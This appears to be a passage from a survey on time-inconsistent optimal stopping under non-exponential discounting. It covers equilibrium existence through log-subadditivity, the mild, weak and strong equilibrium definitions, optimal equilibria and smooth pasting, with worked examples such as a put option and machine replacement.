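Under these conditions, at least one stopping region is an equilibrium. The theorem does not require continuity or any further restriction on how the process moves. It covers quasi-hyperbolic discounting, generalised hyperbolic discounting and every mixture of exponentials that falls to zero. A mixture averages the weights that a group of exponential discounters give to future payoffs. It satisfies decreasing impatience because members who give a high weight to a payoff i periods away also give a high weight to one j periods away, so the average of the product of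 the two weights is at least the product of their averages.

With two states, it was enough to check two candidate rules. With twenty states there are more than a million possible stopping regions, so Huang and Zhou search by repeated best replies, as they do for problems with a last date. For any region S, they define

Θ(S) = {x : f(x) ≥ J(x, T_S)},

where T_S is again the next time the process enters S. This is the set of states in which a self would stop if all later selves used S, so Θ(S) is the best reply to S, and an equilibrium is a region with Θ(S) = S. A best reply is never empty, because waiting is worth at most δ(1) times the highest possible payoff, and a self who can get more than that by stopping will stop.

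The method starts with a stopping region that contains every state and applies Θ repeatedly. The first application removes the states where waiting one period is better than stopping. The selves in the remaining states then face longer waits, so they compare again, and more states may be removed.

We can follow these rounds in Huang and Zhou's numerical example. A company can carry out a plan that brings in revenue of 1. Each period, the plan's cost is equally likely to be multiplied or divided by 1.3. The possible costs include 0.592, 0.769, 1, 1.3 and 1.69. Stopping pays 1 minus the cost, or nothing if the cost is above 1, and the discount function is δ(t) = 1/(1 + 0.2t).

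The first round assumes that every self stops. At a cost of 0.769, investing now yields 0.231 and waiting one period is worth 0.170, so this self still stops. At a cost of 1, investing yields nothing, but the cost may fall to 0.769 next period, so this self prefers to wait. At costs of 1.3 and above, stopping yields nothing either now or next period, and the agent stops when indifferent. The first round therefore removes only the cost of 1 from the set of costs at which the agent stops.

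In the second round, the self at 1.3 knows that the self at 1 will wait. Waiting can now lead to an investment at 0.769, so 1.3 is removed from the investment region as well. The third round removes 1.69, and each later round removes one more cost level. The process never finishes, but the regions shrink towards the limit "invest once the cost is 0.769 or less", which is an equilibrium.

### The step that needs both assumptions

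This method can fail if a state drops out in one round and returns in the next, as the farmer's low state did under her second discount function. Huang and Zhou rule this out by showing that when a region S shrinks to its best reply S′ = Θ(S), waiting does not become less valuable in any state. A self who already preferred to wait therefore still does.

Consider a self in state x who waits, and suppose the process first enters S after m periods, in state y. If y is also in S′, the shrinking of the region makes no difference. If y has just dropped out, the process continues for another n periods, say, until it enters S′ in some state z. The self at y gives the final payoff a weight of δ(n), while the self at x gives it a weight of δ(m + n). The crucial inequality is

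δ(m + n)f(z) ≥ δ(m)δ(n)f(z).

Log-subadditivity gives δ(m + n) ≥ δ(m)δ(n), and multiplying both sides by f(z) preserves the inequality because f(z) is nonnegative. The self at x therefore values the extra wait at least as highly as δ(m) times the value the self at y gives it. State y dropped out because the self there prefers waiting to stopping, so removing it does not make the self at x worse off.

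Huang and Zhou (2018), in *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time*, explain this with two rewards, one later than the other. A person who can take the earlier reward now discounts the delay between them steeply, because it is about to begin. If this person still prefers the later reward, an earlier self will prefer it even more, because that self sees the same delay from a distance and discounts it less.

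It remains to show that the self at y still prefers to wait when later selves use S′ instead of S. Let α be the largest loss in the value of waiting that this change could cause in any state. α is finite because payoffs are bounded. A loss at x can come only from a loss at some later state y, at least one period away, so it is no larger than δ(1)α. Since this applies to every x, α ≤ δ(1)α. But δ(1) is less than 1, so α cannot be positive, and the change does not reduce the value of waiting for any self.

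Each region therefore lies inside the one before. As the regions shrink, the time until the process enters them increases towards the time until it enters their intersection, and the values of waiting converge. In every state of the intersection, stopping was at least as good as waiting in each round, so it is at least as good in the limit. In every other state, waiting became strictly better at some round and stays strictly better because its value never falls afterwards, so the intersection is an equilibrium.

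### Reasoning in levels

Game theorists sometimes rank players by how many steps they think ahead about one another, and Huang and Zhou identify the nth application of Θ with the nth level of such reasoning. All the selves reconsider at the same time, rather than in order of date as in backward induction, so the procedure can start without a last self.

An agent can begin this reasoning from any rule, including the naive one, under which the owner of the cask waits until age two to sell. At the first level of reasoning, the selves at ages zero and one both expect that sale. The self at age one prefers to sell at once, but the self at age zero still waits. At the second level, the self at age zero realises that next year's self will sell, so he sells immediately. A third level changes nothing, and the owner now follows the sophisticated rule.

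Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2017), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, prove that in continuous time this procedure, started from naive behaviour, always leads to an equilibrium if discounting is log-subadditive and payoffs are not negative. The stopping region only grows along the way. They also consider a smoker who, like Jin and Yang's, keeps putting off quitting, but has a fixed lifespan and finds quitting harder every year. After one step of reasoning, he sees that he would never quit, so he quits at once unless he has less than about two and a half years to live. That rule is already an equilibrium under their definition, although their theorem is about rewards and the smoker faces costs.

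In discrete time, a stopping region that starts from naive behaviour may not keep growing. When one self joins the region, the self before it faces a shorter wait and may now prefer to wait, even though it decided to stop in an earlier round. Huang and Zhou's proof avoids this problem by starting from "stop everywhere" and letting the region shrink.

### Several equilibria and the best one

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but there may be more. Take Huang and Zhou's two-state example, where stopping pays 1 or 2 and the chance of moving up is one half, and give the agent the quasi-hyperbolic discount function δ(n) = 0.7 × 0.95ⁿ. If the next self will stop in either state, waiting in state 1 is worth

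0.665 × 1.5 ≈ 0.998,

which is just under 1, so stopping everywhere is an equilibrium. If no self ever stops in state 1, waiting there is worth

2 × 0.7 × (0.475 + 0.475² + 0.475³ + …) ≈ 1.27,

so stopping only in state 2 is an equilibrium as well. An exponential agent who discounts by the factor 0.665 every period would value this long wait at 0.996 and would always stop. The quasi-hyperbolic agent takes the same loss in the first period but much smaller losses afterwards, so for this agent a long wait can be worthwhile even when a short one is not.

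No self prefers "stop everywhere" to the other rule. In state 1 it yields 1 instead of 1.27, and in state 2 both rules yield 2. It is still an equilibrium because a single self in state 1 cannot make later selves keep waiting.

The company with the uncertain cost also has two equilibria. It can invest once the cost is 0.769 or less, or wait until it is 0.592 or less. At a cost of 0.769, the stricter rule is worth about 0.238 and the looser one 0.231. At a cost of 1, the stricter rule is worth at least 0.139 and the looser one 0.135. At costs of 0.592 or less, the company invests immediately under both rules.

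In both examples, the equilibrium with the smaller stopping region is at least as good in every state, and this holds generally under log-subadditive discounting with non-negative payoffs. Suppose one equilibrium region lies inside another. When the process reaches a state in the larger region but not the smaller one, the self there prefers to wait under the smaller equilibrium rather than stop. By the inequality above, earlier selves benefit from that wait too. The same argument shows that rounds starting from "stop everywhere" never remove a state that belongs to some equilibrium. They therefore lead to the largest equilibrium, which is the least valuable one. In the company's case they lead to 0.769, and the better threshold of 0.592 must be found another way.

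Huang and Zhou call an equilibrium *optimal* if it is worth at least as much as every other equilibrium in every state. Such an equilibrium must be the intersection of all the equilibrium regions, so there can be only one. If it contained a state where the agent waits under another equilibrium, the self in that state would get more from the other equilibrium, so the first would not be optimal.

The intersection of two equilibria is not always an equilibrium itself. Huang and Zhou show, however, that waiting is worth at least as much under the intersection as under either of the two, and that the best reply to it lies inside it. Repeated best replies then lead to a new equilibrium that is at least as good as both. If there are only finitely or countably many states, combining equilibria in this way always leads to the optimal one. With a continuum of states, there may be too many equilibria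 to combine one after another, and Huang and Zhou need two further conditions:

- The payoff function may jump, but only in one direction. It must be either upper or lower semicontinuous.
- For any bounded quantity that depends on next period's state, its expected value must vary continuously with the current state.

These conditions ensure that a countable selection of equilibria is enough. The second holds, for example, if next period's state has a probability density that changes continuously with the current state.

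Such an equilibrium is surprising because the selves disagree about what to do but agree on which equilibrium is best. Their agreement covers only rules that all of them would keep. The cask has only one equilibrium, so that equilibrium is optimal, but today's owner would still pay for a binding contract to wait. *Equilibrium concepts for time-inconsistent stopping problems in continuous time* (2019) makes the same point about equilibrium rules in general, and adds that there is no single right way to define the best payoff over time for an agent whose preferences change.

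Careful reasoning does not always lead an agent to the optimal equilibrium. In Huang and Nguyen-Huu's main example, the owners of a company decide how high its value must rise before they sell. Reasoning from the naive threshold of 1 leads them to an equilibrium threshold of about 0.92, but the best equilibrium threshold is about 0.95.

The selves can also fail to agree when a planner combines the valuations of people who discount at different rates. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) gives three examples that differ in the planner's attitude to the diversity of rates and in how the rates are distributed. In the first example the smallest equilibrium is optimal, in the second a different equilibrium is optimal, and in the third there is no optimal equilibrium.

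### Costs in place of rewards

The theorem fails without the condition that payoffs are nonnegative. Suppose a homeowner can repair an old roof at a cost of 1. Each year that he leaves it, the roof has a 0.1 chance of collapsing, and then he must replace it at once for 5. His discount function is δ(n) = 0.7 × 0.98ⁿ, which is log-subadditive.

If next year's self will repair the roof, waiting costs 0.686 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.96 in today's terms. Repairing now costs 1, so he waits. If no future self will repair it, waiting costs about 2.91, so he repairs it now. Therefore, neither "repair now" nor "wait for the collapse" is an equilibrium.

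Now suppose the same amounts are prices. The farmer can sell her field for 1, or for 5 if it is rezoned, which has a 0.1 chance of happening each year. She has the homeowner's discount function, so waiting is again worth 0.96 if next year's self will sell and 2.91 if no self ever sells for 1. Because she wants the larger amount, selling now is an equilibrium (1 is more than 0.96), and so is waiting for rezoning (2.91 is more than 1). The homeowner's problem has no equilibrium with the same numbers, because the homeowner wants the smaller amount.

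In the general proof, a cost makes f(z) negative, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality:

δ(m + n)f(z) ≤ δ(m)δ(n)f(z).

A self who faces a cost now gains a lot by putting it off, because the discount is steep over a delay that begins immediately. An earlier self, for whom the same delay is still in the future, gains less from it and may prefer that the later self pay on time. Earlier selves can therefore be worse off when a state drops out of the stopping region, and some of them may go back to stopping. The owner of the leaking tap was in this position.

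The homeowner's roof problem is guaranteed to have an equilibrium under increasing impatience, the opposite of the condition that guarantees one for the farmer. Increasing impatience means that δ(n) ≤ δ(1)ⁿ for all n, so a long wait discounts at least as much as repeated short ones. The three-line proof then works with every inequality reversed.

Adding a constant to every payoff does not turn a cost problem into an equivalent reward problem. If the homeowner received an extra 5 on stopping, repair would pay 4 and collapse would pay 0. But he would discount the extra 5 for as long as he waited, which would give him a new reason to repair early.

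Tan and colleagues study an agent who minimises costs in continuous time and whose discount function is a mixture of exponentials. They find that some of these problems have no equilibrium, even though all such discount functions are log-subadditive. This result also depends on their definition of equilibrium. Under Huang and Nguyen-Huu's definition, stopping everywhere is always an equilibrium in continuous time, whatever the sign of the payoff.

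### Is log-subadditivity necessary?

Log-subadditivity is not necessary in every problem, as Huang and Zhou's own example with δ(2) = 1/2 showed, although they remark that it can count as necessary. The proof for two states used only δ(n) ≥ δ(1)ⁿ, which is weaker than log-subadditivity.

The weaker condition is not enough in general. Suppose δ takes the values 0.7, 0.65, 0.5, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 for waits of one to six years and then falls slowly towards zero. Every δ(n) is at least 0.7ⁿ, so a farmer who can sell every year always has an equilibrium. But δ(2)δ(2) = 0.4225 is greater than δ(4) = 0.3, so log-subadditivity fails.

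Now suppose buyers come only every second year. The field sells for 1 at first, and between one visit and the next there is a one-half chance of rezoning, which permanently raises the price to 2.1. If the next low-state self to meet a buyer will sell, waiting is worth

0.65 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 2.1) ≈ 1.008,

so the farmer waits. If no low-state self will sell, waiting is worth at most

2.1 × (½ × 0.65 + ¼ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.2) = 0.945,

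so she sells. Neither stationary rule is an equilibrium.

A similar problem exists for every discount function that violates log-subadditivity. Suppose δ(i + j) < δ(i)δ(j) for some i and j. Let stopping pay 1 in a low state and h in a high state that the process never leaves. From the low state, the process returns to the low state after i periods with a small probability q, and otherwise reaches the high state after j periods. Stopping on the way pays nothing, so no self stops there. Choose h so that

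(1 − q)δ(j)h is very slightly more than 1 − qδ(i).

If low-state selves stop, waiting in the low state is worth qδ(i) + (1 − q)δ(j)h, which is slightly more than 1, so each of them would rather wait. If they never stop, each return to the low state leads to another attempt to reach the high state, and waiting is worth

(1 − q)h[δ(j) + qδ(i + j) + q²δ(2i + j) + …].

For small q, this is approximately

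1 − q[δ(i) − δ(i + j)/δ(j)].

The bracket is positive because log-subadditivity fails for i and j. So when q is small enough and h is close enough to its lower limit, waiting is worth less than 1 and each low-state self prefers to stop. The problem has no stationary pure equilibrium, even though it has finitely many states and no negative payoffs.

Huang and Zhou's remark is therefore correct if it is about guaranteeing an equilibrium in every problem. A discount function guarantees a stationary pure equilibrium in every problem with bounded, non-negative payoffs if and only if it is log-subadditive. Without that property, whether an equilibrium exists depends on the particular process and payoffs, or on allowing rules that use dates or lotteries, as in the farmer's case.

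The condition is plausible for personal impatience but less so for discounting at market rates. Huang and Zhou point out that if δ(t) is the price of a bond that pays 1 at date t, log-subadditivity means that the interest rate agreed today for a future loan never exceeds today's rate for a loan of the same length. This often fails in bond markets, since lenders may expect rates to rise. A firm that reapplied such a discount curve at every date would not be guaranteed an equilibrium. For this reason, Huang and Zhou restrict their theory to a person's own time preference. Jin and Yang's general theory allows many other kinds of changing preference, but they also assume decreasing impatience and non-negative rewards when they apply it to non-exponential discounting.

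## Three definitions of equilibrium in continuous time

### A self that acts for no time

In discrete time, a self who waits delays stopping by at least one period, but in continuous time no self controls an interval of positive length. Suppose the rule is to stop in state x, and the self at x waits instead. The next self arrives at once, finds the process still at x, and stops. Waiting causes no delay, so the self at x neither gains nor loses by it.

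A self who stops when the rule is to wait does change the outcome, because stopping takes only an instant and ends the problem. The difficulty therefore concerns only the selves who should stop. Three definitions of equilibrium are in use. They agree about the selves who should wait:

f(x) ≤ J(x, T_S) for every state x outside S.

Here T_S is the first time after 0 at which the process is in S. For every state x inside S, the definitions require different things:

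- **Mild equilibrium:** f(x) ≥ J(x, T_S).
- **Weak equilibrium:** lim inf [f(x) − J(x, T_S^ε)]/ε ≥ 0 as ε falls to 0.
- **Strong equilibrium:** there is some ε₀ > 0 such that f(x) ≥ J(x, T_S^ε) for every ε between 0 and ε₀.

The time T_S^ε is the first moment at or after ε at which the process is in S. It describes a self who holds off stopping for a short time ε, after which everyone follows the rule again. (The lower limit, lim inf, is the ordinary limit whenever there is one.)

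In a mild equilibrium, no self in S would gain by waiting for the next visit to S. In a weak equilibrium, a self in S may gain by waiting briefly, but the gain per unit of time must go to zero as the wait gets shorter. In a strong equilibrium, no self in S gains by a sufficiently short wait, though how short it must be may depend on the state.

The mild definition comes from Huang and Nguyen-Huu. Christensen and Lindensjö (2018) proposed the weak definition in a slightly different form in *On Finding Equilibrium Stopping Times for Time-Inconsistent Markovian Problems*. In their version, the self at x waits until the process has moved a small distance h from x, and they divide the gain by the average time this takes. Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou added the strong definition in *Equilibrium concepts for time-inconsistent stopping problems in continuous time* and named all three.

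### Why "stop everywhere" is always a mild equilibrium

The mild condition for states in S is trivial for most processes, although it has the same form as in discrete time. A continuous-time Markov chain stays in each state for a random length of time and then jumps, so just after time 0 it is still where it started. A one-dimensional diffusion, such as the standard model of a share price, moves continuously under random noise. If the noise never vanishes, a diffusion crosses its starting level infinitely often in any period after it starts, however short. In both cases a process that starts in S is in S again at once, so T_S = 0, J(x, T_S) = f(x), and the condition compares f(x) with itself.

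Only the condition on waiting states is left, and there are no waiting states when S is the whole state space. "Stop everywhere" is therefore a mild equilibrium for every discount function and payoff, even when every self would much rather wait. Proving that a mild equilibrium exists gives almost no information unless the proof also identifies which one.

There are usually many other mild equilibria. For example, suppose a put option gives its holder the right to sell a share for 100 at any time. The share price grows by 8 per cent a year on average with a volatility of 40 per cent, and the holder's discount function is 1/(1 + 0.08t). A formula of Huang and Zhou then implies that "exercise once the price is a or lower" is a mild equilibrium for every a from about 47 upwards. One of these rules is to exercise at 99, which gives up the option for a payoff of 1.

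Huang and Zhou therefore treat finding equilibria as only half of Strotz's programme and choosing the best one as the other half. As in discrete time, if discounting is log-subadditive and payoffs are non-negative, smaller equilibrium regions are at least as good in every state. For the put, the rule with the threshold of 47 is best. They prove that, for one-dimensional processes, the intersection of all closed mild equilibria is an optimal mild equilibrium if the discounted payoff satisfies certain limits on its long-run size. Without those limits, there may be no optimal equilibrium. There may also be more than one optimal equilibrium, which cannot happen in their discrete-time theory.

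### When the first-order test gives zero

The weak definition gives the selves in S a real alternative to stopping, but it measures the benefit of that alternative only to first order in ε. A two-state example from Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou, which they liken to selling a house, shows what this first-order comparison can miss.

Suppose a house sells for 5 in a good market and for 1 in a bad one. The market switches in either direction at a rate of ½ per year, so the chance of a switch within a short time ε is about ε/2. The owner is very impatient, with discount function δ(t) = 1/√(1 + 4t), and the rule is to sell in either market.

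In a bad market, an owner who waits for a time ε has a chance of about ε/2 of getting 4 more, so the expected gain is about 2ε. The discount rate starts at 2 a year, so discounting reduces the value by about 2ε. The gain and the loss cancel, so the limit in the weak definition is zero and the rule satisfies that definition.

But the discount rate is 2/(1 + 4t), which starts to fall as soon as the wait begins. The exact value of waiting for a time ε is

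(3 − 2e^(−ε))/√(1 + 4ε) ≈ 1 + ε².

| Length of wait in years | Value of waiting | Gain per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0060 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 1.000095 | 0.0095 |
| 0.001 | 1.000001 | 0.0010 |

Every short wait beats selling at once for 1, even though the gain per unit of time shrinks to zero as the wait gets shorter. Similarly, a slope of zero in calculus does not guarantee a maximum. Christensen and Lindensjö acknowledged that their definition permits equilibria like this one.

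Under the strong definition, the rule is not an equilibrium, because waiting is profitable for arbitrarily small ε. The same is true in discrete time. If the owner could sell only at fixed dates, one year apart or less, waiting for the next date would be worth more than 1, so "sell in either market" would not be an equilibrium.

Whether a weak equilibrium is also strong depends on the shape of the discount function. With plain hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + βt), the second-order term lowers the payoff from waiting whenever the first-order terms cancel. In two-state problems of this kind, every weak equilibrium is therefore strong.

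### Markov chains: an optimal mild equilibrium is strong

The mild definition is too permissive on its own, but its best equilibrium also meets the strictest of the three definitions. Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou prove this for continuous-time Markov chains under the following assumptions:

- there are finitely or countably many states, and the chain is certain to reach each of them from any other;
- payoffs are non-negative and bounded, and so are the rates at which the chain leaves its states;
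- the discount function is log-subadditive, not exponential, and falls to zero;
- it has a finite, non-zero rate of decline at the start, so δ′(0) exists and is negative.

The proof removes one state x from an optimal mild equilibrium S and shows that the self at x cannot gain. If the smaller region is also a mild equilibrium, S is at least as good by the definition of optimality. If the smaller region is not a mild equilibrium, some waiting self at a state y now prefers to stop, so the removal has made that self worse off. The removal affects this self only when the process would have stopped at x. By log-subadditivity, the loss at y is then at most a discounted share of the loss at x, so the self at x must have lost as well.

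This shows that a long wait, until the process reaches another state of S, is no better than stopping at x. The strong definition is about short waits. The link between them is that log-subadditivity implies

δ(t) ≥ e^(δ′(0)t) for all t,

with strict inequality at long delays, because δ is not exponential. The first-order test at x amounts to valuing the wait until the next jump as if the initial discount rate lasted for ever. Since the true rate falls, the real long wait is worth strictly more than that. If even the real long wait is no better than stopping, the first-order test must show a strict loss from waiting. A strict first-order loss outweighs any second-order gain when ε is small, so S is a strong equilibrium. (Removing x also changes the values of other waiting selves, which the authors handle with the same bound on losses.)

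The house shows the size of this margin. In a bad market, waiting for a good one is worth 2.19 under the owner's discount function, but only 1 at a constant rate of 2 a year. Let b be the price in a bad market. Selling there can be part of an optimal equilibrium only if b is at least 2.19, whereas the first-order test already shows a loss from waiting once b is above 1. As b varies, the example separates all the definitions:

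| Price b in a bad market | "Sell only in a good market" | "Sell in either market" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Strong and optimal | Mild, not weak |
| Exactly 1 | Strong and optimal | Weak, not strong |
| Between 1 and 2.19 | Strong and optimal | Strong, not optimal |
| Exactly 2.19 | Strong and optimal | Strong and optimal |
| Between 2.19 and 5 | Not an equilibrium | Strong and optimal |

Even the strong definition can therefore leave a choice between equilibria, as it does here when b is between 1 and 2.19.

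### Building the best equilibrium from nothing

Huang and Zhou's discrete-time method starts from the rule "stop everywhere" and removes states. It does not help find mild equilibria in continuous time, because stopping everywhere is already a mild equilibrium. The intersection of all mild equilibria is the optimal one, but computing it this way requires finding them all first. Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou instead start from an empty stopping region and add states.

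Each round adds a state to the region if stopping there is strictly better than waiting under every region that contains the states added so far but not this one. Every mild equilibrium must contain such a state, since otherwise a self would be waiting where stopping is better. The growing region therefore stays within the smallest mild equilibrium. Its limit is itself a mild equilibrium, so it is the smallest, and hence optimal. The proof needs only log-subadditivity and the bounds on payoffs and rates. If δ′(0) also exists and is negative, the limit is a strong equilibrium, even for a chain that cannot reach every state.

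One of their examples has four states with payoffs of 10, 40, 46 and 100, and the discount function 1/(1 + 3t). The state that pays 100 joins the stopping set in the first round. From 40, the chain can move only to 100, after one year on average. Waiting for 100 is worth 38.6, so 40 joins too. From 46, the chain moves after half a year on average, to 100 with probability 0.8 and to 40 otherwise. Waiting for 100, even if the chain passes through 40 first, is worth 46.5, so 46 does not join yet.

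In the second round, the self at 46 takes as given that the self at 40 will stop. Waiting is then worth only 45.5, so 46 joins the stopping region. The state that pays 10 never joins, because waiting there is worth 37 even if every other self stops. The procedure ends with the stopping region {40, 46, 100}.

With exponential discounting, the procedure always finishes after one round and gives the classical optimal rule. The second round was needed here because the self at 46 had relied on a later self to wait, but that later self would stop.

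### One-dimensional diffusions

The proof for chains does not work for a diffusion, because removing a single point from an interval does not change when the process first enters it. Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Equilibria of Time-inconsistent Stopping for One-dimensional Diffusion Processes*, found another route to much the same results. They keep log-subadditive discounting and non-negative payoffs, and add these conditions:

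- The average motion and the noise of the process vary with the state in a controlled way (both are Lipschitz continuous), and the noise is never zero.
- The payoff is continuous, and twice continuously differentiable except at separated points.
- The discounted payoff tends to zero over time, and its largest value along a path is not too variable.
- The value of waiting is sufficiently smooth in time and state. For bounded payoffs, a mixture of exponentials ensures this if it puts little enough weight on very high rates, as generalised hyperbolic discounting does.
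- The stopping region consists of closed intervals and isolated points. This excludes regions whose pieces pile up at a boundary point.

Let V(x) be the value of following the rule from state x, which is f(x) inside S and J(x, T_S) outside. Besides the usual condition on waiting states, a weak equilibrium has to meet two requirements. The slope of V just to the left of any state in S must be at least as large as the slope just to the right, and the discounted payoff must have no tendency to rise inside S. The second requirement is

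δ′(0)f(x) + μ(x)f′(x) + ½σ(x)²f″(x) ≤ 0,

where μ is the average rate of movement and σ the size of the noise. Where the payoff has a kink, this must hold on both sides.

The requirement on slopes comes from the way diffusions move. In a short time ε, a diffusion typically travels a distance proportional to √ε, which is much larger than ε. If V has an upward kink at x, a self at x gains from movements in either direction, and this gain is proportional to √ε. The gain divided by ε therefore grows without limit as ε shrinks.

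This is why the put option's high thresholds fail. Suppose the rule is to exercise at 60 or below. At 60, the payoff of 40 falls by 1 for each unit the price rises, while the value of waiting, just above 60, falls by only 0.59. A holder at 60 who waits one day gains about 0.2 from this kink, and the wait costs only about 0.01. The slopes match only at the threshold of 47. Bayraktar and colleagues show that exercising at 47 or below is the put's only weak equilibrium and its only strong one. More generally, if the payoff is differentiable at the boundary of a weak equilibrium, the two slopes there must be equal, which is the smooth pasting condition of classical stopping theory.

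An optimal mild equilibrium is also a weak equilibrium, and the proof is by contradiction. If it broke one of the two requirements at some state, one could cut a small interval out of the stopping region there. The selves in the interval would gain by waiting until the process leaves it, and by log-subadditivity, earlier selves would not lose. The smaller region would then be a better mild equilibrium, contradicting the optimality of the original.

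A weak equilibrium is also strong if, at every state in S, either the slope strictly falls or the discounted payoff strictly tends to fall on at least one side. Every state in the smallest mild equilibrium either has this property or is arbitrarily close to states that do. If the states with this property form a closed region of the permitted kind, the smallest mild equilibrium is strong, as it is in all three of the paper's examples.

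One of these examples repeats the problem of the house in bad times. An asset's price grows at an average rate equal to the owner's initial discount rate, say 10 per cent a year, and the owner receives the price up to a cap K when selling. With δ(t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t), growth and discounting cancel at first, so "sell at any price" is a weak equilibrium. It is not strong, because well below the cap, a year's wait multiplies the expected price by 1.105, while discounting divides it by only 1.1. The optimal equilibrium is to wait until the price reaches K.

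In another example, the process is a standard Brownian motion, the discount function is δ(t) = 1/(1 + t/2), and the payoff has two peaks one unit apart, with values 0.42 and 1. From the lower peak, waiting for the higher one gives an expected discounted payoff of 0.454, which is more than 0.42, so stopping only at the higher peak is optimal. Stopping at either peak is also a strong equilibrium if the payoff is low enough everywhere else.

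The definitions also differ in the classical case of exponential discounting. Bayraktar and colleagues note that every weak equilibrium is then an optimal stopping rule, whereas "stop everywhere" is a mild equilibrium even when it is a poor rule. Conversely, Christensen and Lindensjö prove that every optimal rule for a time-consistent problem is a weak equilibrium.

### Where the guarantees end

These theorems assume that all selves value a given payoff alike and disagree only about delay. Christensen and Lindensjö allow the payoff itself to depend on which self is judging it, and they give an example with no equilibrium in pure rules. The process moves between two middle states, A and B, until it reaches the left or right end. From A, it goes to the left end or to B with equal probability. From B, it goes to A or to the right end with equal probability. There is no discounting. The self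 at A assigns 1 to stopping at A, 3 to stopping at B and 0 to either end. The self at B assigns 1 to stopping at B, 4 to the left end and 0 to everything else.

If both selves stop, the self at A would rather wait, which is worth 1.5. If only the self at A stops, waiting is worth nothing to the self at B, who would rather stop. If only the self at B stops, it would rather wait, because a single wait is worth 1.25. If neither stops, the self at A gets nothing and would rather take 1. The example was stated in discrete time, with a note that it carries over to a continuous-time chain. There, the same four comparisons rule out a weak equilibrium, but "stop everywhere" is still a mild equilibrium.

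All the existence results above for optimal, weak and strong equilibria assume non-negative payoffs, so they also leave out problems with costs. Tan and colleagues' cost problems can lack a weak equilibrium.

In *Local $W_p^{2,1}$ convergence of penalization for time-inconsistent stopping problems* (October 2026), Luo and Yu still described general conditions for weak equilibria as "underdeveloped". They replace the stopping problem with an easier one that depends on a parameter K, then let K grow without limit. When non-exponential discounting causes the inconsistency, the easier problem is that of an agent who can stop only at random moments, which arrive at rate K. If the solutions for finite K converge and do not grow too fast with the state, then under some regularity conditions their limit gives a weak equilibrium. This result covers many kinds of inconsistency, but applying it requires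 first finding or bounding the solutions for finite K.

*Local time pushed mixed stopping and smooth fit for time-inconsistent stopping problems* (2022) cites a result on the existence of optimal mild equilibria for diffusions in several dimensions. The table gives the main guarantees for chains and one-dimensional diffusions.

| Definition | Rule known to exist | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
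| Mild | "Stop everywhere" | The process returns to its starting state at once. Any discount function and any payoff will do. |
| Optimal mild | The smallest mild equilibrium | Log-subadditive discounting and non-negative payoffs. For chains, bounded payoffs and jump rates. For diffusions, noise that never vanishes, a continuous payoff and limits on the discounted payoff's long-run size. |
| Weak | The same rule | As for optimal mild. For chains, also a negative δ′(0). For diffusions, also the smoothness conditions and a region of closed intervals and isolated points. |
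| Strong | The same rule | For chains, as for weak, with non-exponential discounting. For diffusions, as for weak, and the states where waiting brings a strict loss must form a closed region of the permitted kind. |

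## Threshold rules and smooth pasting under non-exponential discounting

The existence theorems for diffusions do not cover an agent who must pay to stop. Economists usually calculate a threshold for such problems directly by smooth pasting. This method always produces a threshold, but that threshold may not be an equilibrium when discounting is not exponential.

### When to replace a machine

Suppose a firm owns an old machine whose upkeep currently costs x a year. At any time it can pay K = 100 for a replacement that needs no upkeep. The upkeep follows a *geometric Brownian motion*,

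dX = μX dt + σX dW,

where W is a standard Brownian motion. Percentage changes in X have a constant average μ and a constant volatility σ, and X never reaches zero. Let upkeep grow by 2 per cent a year on average with a volatility of 20 per cent, and let the firm discount exponentially at r = 0.08.

If the firm never replaces the machine, its expected discounted cost is L(x) = x/(r − μ) = x/0.06. If it replaces the machine when upkeep first reaches y, the expected cost from any lower x is

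V(x) = L(x) + (x/y)^α [K − L(y)].

The factor (x/y)^α is the average discount factor for a payment made when upkeep first reaches y. The firm then pays K and avoids a future cost of L(y). The exponent α is the positive solution of ½σ²α(α − 1) + μα = r and equals 2 here.

Smooth pasting selects y by requiring the cost of waiting to meet the cost of stopping with equal slope. The cost of stopping is always 100, so its slope is zero, and the requirement V′(y) = 0 becomes

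α[K − L(y)] + yL′(y) = 0.

With these numbers, y = 12.

Other thresholds fail in one of two ways. If the firm replaces the machine when upkeep reaches 20, its expected cost at an upkeep of 15 is about 119, so it would do better to pay 100 at once. If it replaces the machine at 9, V rises towards 100 with a slope of 5.6 and then turns flat. This kink makes it worthwhile to wait briefly at 9, as it did at the put option's high thresholds.

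Choosing y to minimise V(x) gives the same equation for every starting point x, so all selves of an exponential discounter agree on the threshold.

The threshold 12 is optimal among all stopping rules, not only among thresholds, if two more conditions hold. Below 12, V must not exceed 100, and it doesn't because it rises steadily to 100 at 12. Above 12, upkeep must be at least rK = 8 a year, the interest that the firm saves by postponing the payment, and it is because 12 exceeds 8. The costs paid so far plus the discounted value of V therefore never fall on average, whatever the firm does, so no stopping rule can cost less than V(x), which is the cost of the threshold rule. Upkeep already exceeds the interest once it passes 8, but the firm waits until 12 because upkeep may fall again.

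Tan and colleagues use a more general version as their benchmark. The running cost c(x) is any smooth, increasing and concave function of x, with conditions that rule out both replacing immediately and never replacing as optimal. Smooth pasting again gives a single threshold, which is optimal.

### One value for each discount rate

Now suppose the firm has two equal owners, who discount at 8 and 18 per cent, and it averages their valuations. Its discount function is the two-rate mixture

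δ(t) = ½e^(−0.08t) + ½e^(−0.18t),

whose discount rate starts at 13 per cent and falls towards 8.

For a given threshold y, the classical formula gives each owner's expected cost w(x; r), using that owner's L and α. The firm's cost V(x) is the average of the two owners' costs. Wei and Wei (2024), in *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting*, explain that splitting the problem by owner helps because each owner's discount rate is constant, whereas splitting it by self would require infinitely many differential equations, each valid only for an instant.

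Smooth pasting then applies only to the average:

avg{α(r)[K − L(y; r)] + yL′(y; r)} = 0,

where avg is the weighted average over the discount rates. The solution is y = 17.1. On their own, the patient owner would replace the machine at 12 and the impatient one at 24. At 17.1 their individual cost curves have slopes of −5 and +5, so neither is smooth there, but the average is.

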